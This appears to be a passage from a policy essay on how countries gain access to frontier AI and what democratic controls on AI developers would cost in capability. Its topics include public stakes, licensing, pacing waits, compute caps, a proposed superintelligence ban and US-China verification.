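Open weights also keep followers close to the frontier, as long as developers continue publishing them. Leicht believes that Chinese companies are abandoning open release. The evidence is mixed. Alibaba has kept some models closed, but Moonshot was still publishing weights in 2026. If the best Chinese developers closed their models, countries with no developer of their own would lose their main alternative to American companies.

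Buying access is the quickest way to get close to the frontier, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the seller and the seller's government. Leicht suggests that countries offer sites, electricity or money for American-owned data centers in exchange for guaranteed access. A developer that broke such an agreement would lose compute it had already paid for. This gives the host some protection, though probably not against a government that considers a model dangerous.

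### Countries that use other countries' models

Adoption figures for the United States and China depend heavily on definitions. In a 2024 survey cited by CSIS, 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A 2025 McKinsey survey found almost no difference. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese.

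Microsoft estimates that about 59 percent of people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore used AI, compared with 45 percent in Norway and 41 percent in France. None of these countries builds frontier models, yet a larger share of their people used AI than in the United States, which does. Microsoft based the estimates on data from its own products, with corrections, and counted occasional chatbot users the same as programmers who use AI all day.

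Business surveys show a similar pattern. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42 percent in Denmark, 38 percent in Finland and 35 percent in Sweden. All three countries have strong unions, which evidently don't prevent companies from adopting AI. Leicht recommends Denmark's combination of easy dismissal, generous but temporary unemployment insurance, and retraining. This combination may help, but Sweden protects jobs more strictly and isn't far behind. All three countries are also rich and highly digitized, which could explain much of their lead over the rest of Europe.

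Users can gain a lot from a technology that somebody else owns. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. How much of the value an AI developer can keep depends on the next-best model. Suppose a frontier model would save a Norwegian company $4 million a year, and an older open model would save it $3 million after the cost of running it. The frontier developer can't charge more than $1 million a year, or the company will choose the open model. Open models therefore lower the price even for companies that never use them.

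A widening gap would shift more of the gains to the developer. If the open model saved only $1 million, the developer could charge up to $3 million. The company would be better off than without AI, but it could still lose customers to foreign competitors that got the frontier model earlier.

The country at the frontier can also benefit from models built by countries behind it. CSIS reports that Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Some of America's success in using AI therefore comes from Chinese models.

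Profits and the tax on them still go mainly to the developer's country, whose government can also influence who gets the next model. A country has more bargaining power if it supplies something the developers can't easily replace. Most countries don't, but the Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines and South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

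## Democratic options and their cost in capability

### The race argument

A lead of a few months looks easy to lose, and for some people this is reason enough to postpone democratic control of AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Democratic control slows frontier work.
2. A country that works more slowly loses its lead.
3. Losing the lead is worse than leaving AI weakly controlled.
4. Democratic control therefore has to wait.

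Anthropic expresses the underlying worry: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." But one can share the worry without accepting the conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he still asks Congress for rules that would slow the company down.

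Whether control slows frontier work depends on the kind of control. Minority board seats for workers, for example, don't visibly reduce investment, but making mass layoffs expensive may discourage radical projects.

Whether a leader loses its lead by slowing down depends on how much it slows. If it is seven months ahead of an equally fast follower and new rules slow the leader by 10 percent, its lead lasts almost six years, compared with 14 months if the rules halve its pace. A follower that copies from the leader would slow down too, so the lead would last longer.

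Whether losing the lead is worse than weak control depends on evidence and on a value judgment about how bad each outcome would be. The likelihood of each outcome is a factual question, though nobody can answer it precisely. Suppose stricter control lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the lead by 10. The stricter control is then worthwhile only if losing the lead would be less than half as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to end democracy elsewhere would reject it, while someone who expects mainly an economic loss would accept it.

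josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. We can't tell from these figures how many would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for slower development.

### Whether control can wait

The race argument also depends on a democracy being able to impose control later. One reason Carvalho gives to doubt this is the growth of the AI companies. Governments that fear a foreign rival may exempt AI developers from ordinary rules. The developers can then buy their way into energy, logistics and other industries, and become partners of the security services. By the time a legislature wanted to regulate them, it would depend on them for much of the economy and for national defense.

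Carvalho also worries that powerful people may stop needing everyone else. Employers have always needed workers, and armies have needed soldiers, which has given ordinary people some leverage. If AI and robots could do both jobs, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or support a basic income. Carvalho compares this to the fate of the samurai, who lost their position once conscripts with rifles could defeat them.

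Carvalho considers this scenario unlikely but catastrophic, and we can't estimate its probability from historical parallels. But predictions of what a Chinese lead would mean are also speculative. The usual reason for wanting to win the race is to protect democracy, and winning under concentrated control of AI would not reliably do that if such control could itself end democracy.

The US government can still overrule a leading AI developer. Its export control order kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from June 12 to July 1, 2026. The order shows that an administration can control an AI company, but because it relied on existing executive powers, it is weaker evidence that voters or Congress can.

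### Which options one country can adopt alone

| Option | Acts mainly on | Can one country adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholding or a dividend fund | Capital, rewards | Yes |
| Worker or public seats on boards | Speed | Yes |
| Competition law and compulsory access | Rewards | Yes |
| Public or multinational laboratory | Capital, compute, talent | Yes, if it is large; smaller countries need partners |
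| Licensing and outside testing | Speed | Yes |
| Enforced pacing | Compute, speed | Yes, but only as long as its lead lasts |
| Lasting ban on the most advanced AI | All of these | It can ban its own, but needs rivals to agree if the ban is to work worldwide |

Small countries have less freedom than the table suggests, because a foreign developer can stop selling there if it dislikes the rules. The United States can regulate most of the leading developers directly.

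### Public shares and a dividend fund

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the company. The government took no board seat. Two months later, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies to consider if the technology severely disrupted the economy.

A fund that buys new shares gives a developer more capital, so it should not reduce the developer's capability. This claim is fairly well founded, since developers already raise money from pension managers, and state funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have bought into American developers. The difficulty is the price, since a 10 percent stake in Anthropic would have cost about $150 billion at its offering price of $83 a share. The founders' 1.7 billion shares are about 9 percent of the company, which implies that it was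 worth roughly $1.5 trillion at that price.

A government could instead demand shares for free, which would reduce the reward for success. In the earlier worked example, inventors make an effort only if success pays at least 6.1 times as much as failure. If it pays eight times as much, a free 10 percent stake lowers the ratio to 7.2, and inventors still make the effort. A 25 percent stake lowers it to 6.0, and they stop. The real threshold is unknown, and no government has taken a large free stake in a frontier developer, so any estimate of the effect on capability is a guess.

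The dividends would be small at first. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 imply an adjusted operating profit of about $7.4 billion a year, and a tenth of that is about $2 per American. A passive stake like the one in Intel would also give citizens an income but no say in how the company is run.

### Public and worker directors

The closest recent American example of a public board seat is at US Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the US government received a special share that lets it appoint a director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A few months later, the government reportedly threatened to use its veto to stop US Steel from idling a plant in Illinois, and the company dropped the plan. Similar intervention at an AI developer could reduce the developer's capability if officials protected jobs or sites that it no longer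 needed.

OpenAI accepted a different form of public influence in October 2025. To keep the attorneys general of California and Delaware from blocking its restructuring, it agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation could halt a model's release.

Worker directors might slow an AI developer on purpose. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, and employees who own shares gain when their company grows quickly.

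The main loss of capability would probably come from slower decisions. Studies of minority seats mostly cover much smaller firms, so they give only a rough idea of how long the delays would be.

### Competition law and compulsory access

In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. A similar rule for frontier models could require developers to license their parameters or sell access to rivals on fair terms.

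How much a sharing requirement would reduce capability depends heavily on how soon developers must share their models. A developer might spend $8 billion on a model and earn $1 billion a month from it for a year, until rivals catch up. If its earnings stopped once the law made it share the model, it would lose $2 billion by sharing after six months but still make a profit of $1 billion by sharing after nine. Even the Bell settlement doesn't show how much less a developer would invest if it expected to have to share, so estimates of this effect for AI are poorly founded.

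Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool. More rivals would make it harder for a few companies to absorb other industries or to punish a country by cutting off its access. But Carvalho notes that how well the leading companies are protected from competition affects only the danger from market power. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, ordinary people would lose their leverage no matter how many companies owned the machines.

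Competition can also make it harder to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If developers agreed to slow down together, they could violate the antitrust laws meant to restrain them, so a government that wants both more competition and a slower pace would probably have to set the pace itself. Compulsory access would also spread valuable model weights to more companies, giving thieves more places to steal them from.

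### A public laboratory

In November 2025 the European Commission began a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a network for AI in science. RAISE is a step toward what supporters call a CERN for AI, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Anthropic's commitments for a single year are nearly 600 times the pilot's budget, so RAISE can't compete at the frontier, though it can help scientists use AI.

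A public laboratory working alongside private companies should slow progress at the frontier only slightly, unless it takes scarce chips and researchers away from them. Replacing the companies with a single laboratory could pool their compute, but it would be riskier because it would end competition between independent teams.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives figures we can use to estimate the benefit of pooling compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but it is divided, so a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which suggests that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If each country pooled all its own chips, American research would then be about three times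 as fast as Chinese research. This estimate is very rough, and it assumes that one large organization would use its chips as effectively as several competing ones. Existing public projects, with their small budgets and poor continuity, give no evidence that it would.

### Licensing and outside testing

California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates what such laws cost. It assumes a company would spend $25 million a year on safety tests, or about 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training budget. People at AI companies said staff time and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. The essay adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and technology that tracks where chips are.

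We can convert this into a lag. The compute used in the largest training runs has roughly quadrupled each year, so a developer that loses 2 percent of its compute falls behind by

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.98)}{\ln 4}\approx 0.015\text{ years}$$

or about five days. If the estimate were ten times too low, the lag would be about two months. The figures come from informal conversations, and the author openly sympathizes with the AI safety movement. Still, even the higher figure is well below China's estimated lag.

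Some safety rules might help preserve a lead. Astral Codex Ten notes that California's law makes developers report how they protect unreleased models, which may encourage them to guard against Chinese spies. According to the essay, more harm is likely to come from laws that burden AI users, such as Colorado's requirement that schools, hospitals and businesses assess their systems for discrimination every year. Such laws would slow the adoption of AI more than they would slow frontier research.

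David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that the cost falls mainly on small companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objects to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. At $2 per chip-hour and 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second, training at that threshold costs about $5.6 million. Testing that cost $25 million would be more than four times as expensive as the training itself. Sacks therefore has a point about low thresholds, but lawmakers can choose a higher one, as California did with a law that applies only above 10²⁶ operations.

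Federal control goes further than these state laws. Lawfare has described the government's nominally voluntary early access to frontier models as a licensing system in practice. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models for 19 days shows how costly a harsher version might be. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue had come from those models, it would have lost about $3.5 billion at its third-quarter rate, less than 3 percent of the money it held before going public.

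The withdrawal probably left most of Anthropic's research unaffected, since it concerned access to finished models. Anthropic had the top-ranked public model again by December. But this was one short interruption at a very rich company. A smaller developer that lost its only product for 19 days might not have recovered.

### Why six weeks of delay may cost only days

In 2026, Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

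Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Both could be right, because Amodei is concerned with Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. At the pace METR measures, the time horizons of competitors' models would grow by about 30 percent in six weeks.

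The modeled delay is so much shorter because research continues. While the large run waits, Anthropic's staff can test better methods on smaller models, and the run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang," meaning that improvements accumulate until the next training run uses them all at once.

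The main loss is the help that the new model would have given researchers during the six weeks. If it would have made research faster by a fraction $s$, a delay of $D$ days costs $Ds$ days of progress at the old speed. Researchers later make this up at the new speed, so the milestone arrives late by

$$\frac{Ds}{1+s}$$

With $D=42$ and $s=0.06$, this is about 2.4 days. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but this simple version shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days.

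Lifland thinks the modeled figure is slightly too low. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would slow capabilities research and could easily matter more than the postponed run.

### The dispute over Amodei's plan

Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). His more specific November plan would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait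 is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

annawang describes how a regulator could enforce such a wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended.

A short wait that applies to every new model can have more effect than a single longer delay. If each of four models doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would cost seven days per model, or 28 in total. The AI Futures Project's estimates are:

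| Measure | Modeled delay | Milestone |
|---|---:|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15 percent cap on compute for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About 1 year | Very rapid AI self-improvement |

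*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap in the last row. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm its estimates. The estimates are very uncertain because nobody has yet observed the fully automated research that the model describes.

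Some critics consider the plan too weak. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei wanted pacing to buy an extra year or two, which a 60-day wait would not do. Häggström (2026) makes a similar objection to the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagining six more generations of Claude. Even if each wait caused a full 14 days of delay, six of them would add up to only 84 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that developers should remain liable for harm, but considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low. A defender could answer that Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, and that the wait is only one part of the plan.

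Sacks objects that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's delay shows that they don't. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't punish the delay. But a company that slows down alone for long enough will fall behind its competitors, while a law would slow them all.

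A government could also abuse the power to block a model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that case-by-case risk assessments are more open to such abuse than a compute cap, which applies equally to every frontier company. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because companies can't be trusted to weigh their own risks in the public interest.

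Much of the disagreement comes down to how long it will take to learn to build very advanced AI safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, will be necessary, and would therefore pause soon and try hard to reach an agreement with China.

### How much pacing a country can afford alone

Parrack argues that the United States has room for some pacing because its lead in compute is more durable than its lead in models. Pacing might also prevent serious failures. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not slow it much overall.

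The 15 percent cap would probably eliminate the American advantage in research compute. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute to improve capabilities. If a Chinese company did the same, an American company with 3.5 times as much compute could reduce its share to about 18 percent and still match the Chinese company's research compute. The cap is slightly below that. The United States might keep its lead for a while because it starts ahead, but not if export controls failed and China gained many more chips.

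In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap on R&D compute to slow research immediately and limits on using new models to have more effect later. They would ideally combine the two.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules. Companies that broke the law would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

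Supporters of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence argue that nobody should take such a large risk with everyone else's future. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." An engineer at Google DeepMind also supports the bill. Both probably know the technology from their work, though they don't necessarily speak for their colleagues.

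The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how courts read this, the ban could cover models that companies already sell. Amodei's objections to stopping development would also apply, since a ban would give up potential benefits in medicine and might let authoritarian states take the lead. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) adds that a country could pause and then have to resume from a worse position.

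The United States would lose the entire advance in capability that the law prevented, which is the purpose of a ban. The loss relative to China is harder to estimate. By scaling01's estimate, China needed about 11 months to match the best American model of April 2026. If American companies had stopped there and the pace of Chinese progress had halved without new American models to copy, China would have needed about 22 months. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but none of the domestic measures in its sponsors' summary depends on other countries agreeing first.

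### Agreements with rivals

Both countries might prefer a slower race to a fast one, but each would gain by continuing while the other slowed, so an agreement to slow down requires that they be able to check on each other. Frontier training is easier to check than most software development because it takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Smaller experiments and better methods are much easier to conceal.

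Two forms of cooperation between the United States and China would not limit what anyone can build. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two governments' existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei notes that the governments have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

A country can develop some of the tools needed for a joint slowdown before it has a partner. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how American companies divide their compute between research and serving customers. Chips that report their location would help enforce export controls now and could later help inspectors monitor a treaty. Such measures would reduce capability only slightly and would make it easier to slow down together if China agreed.
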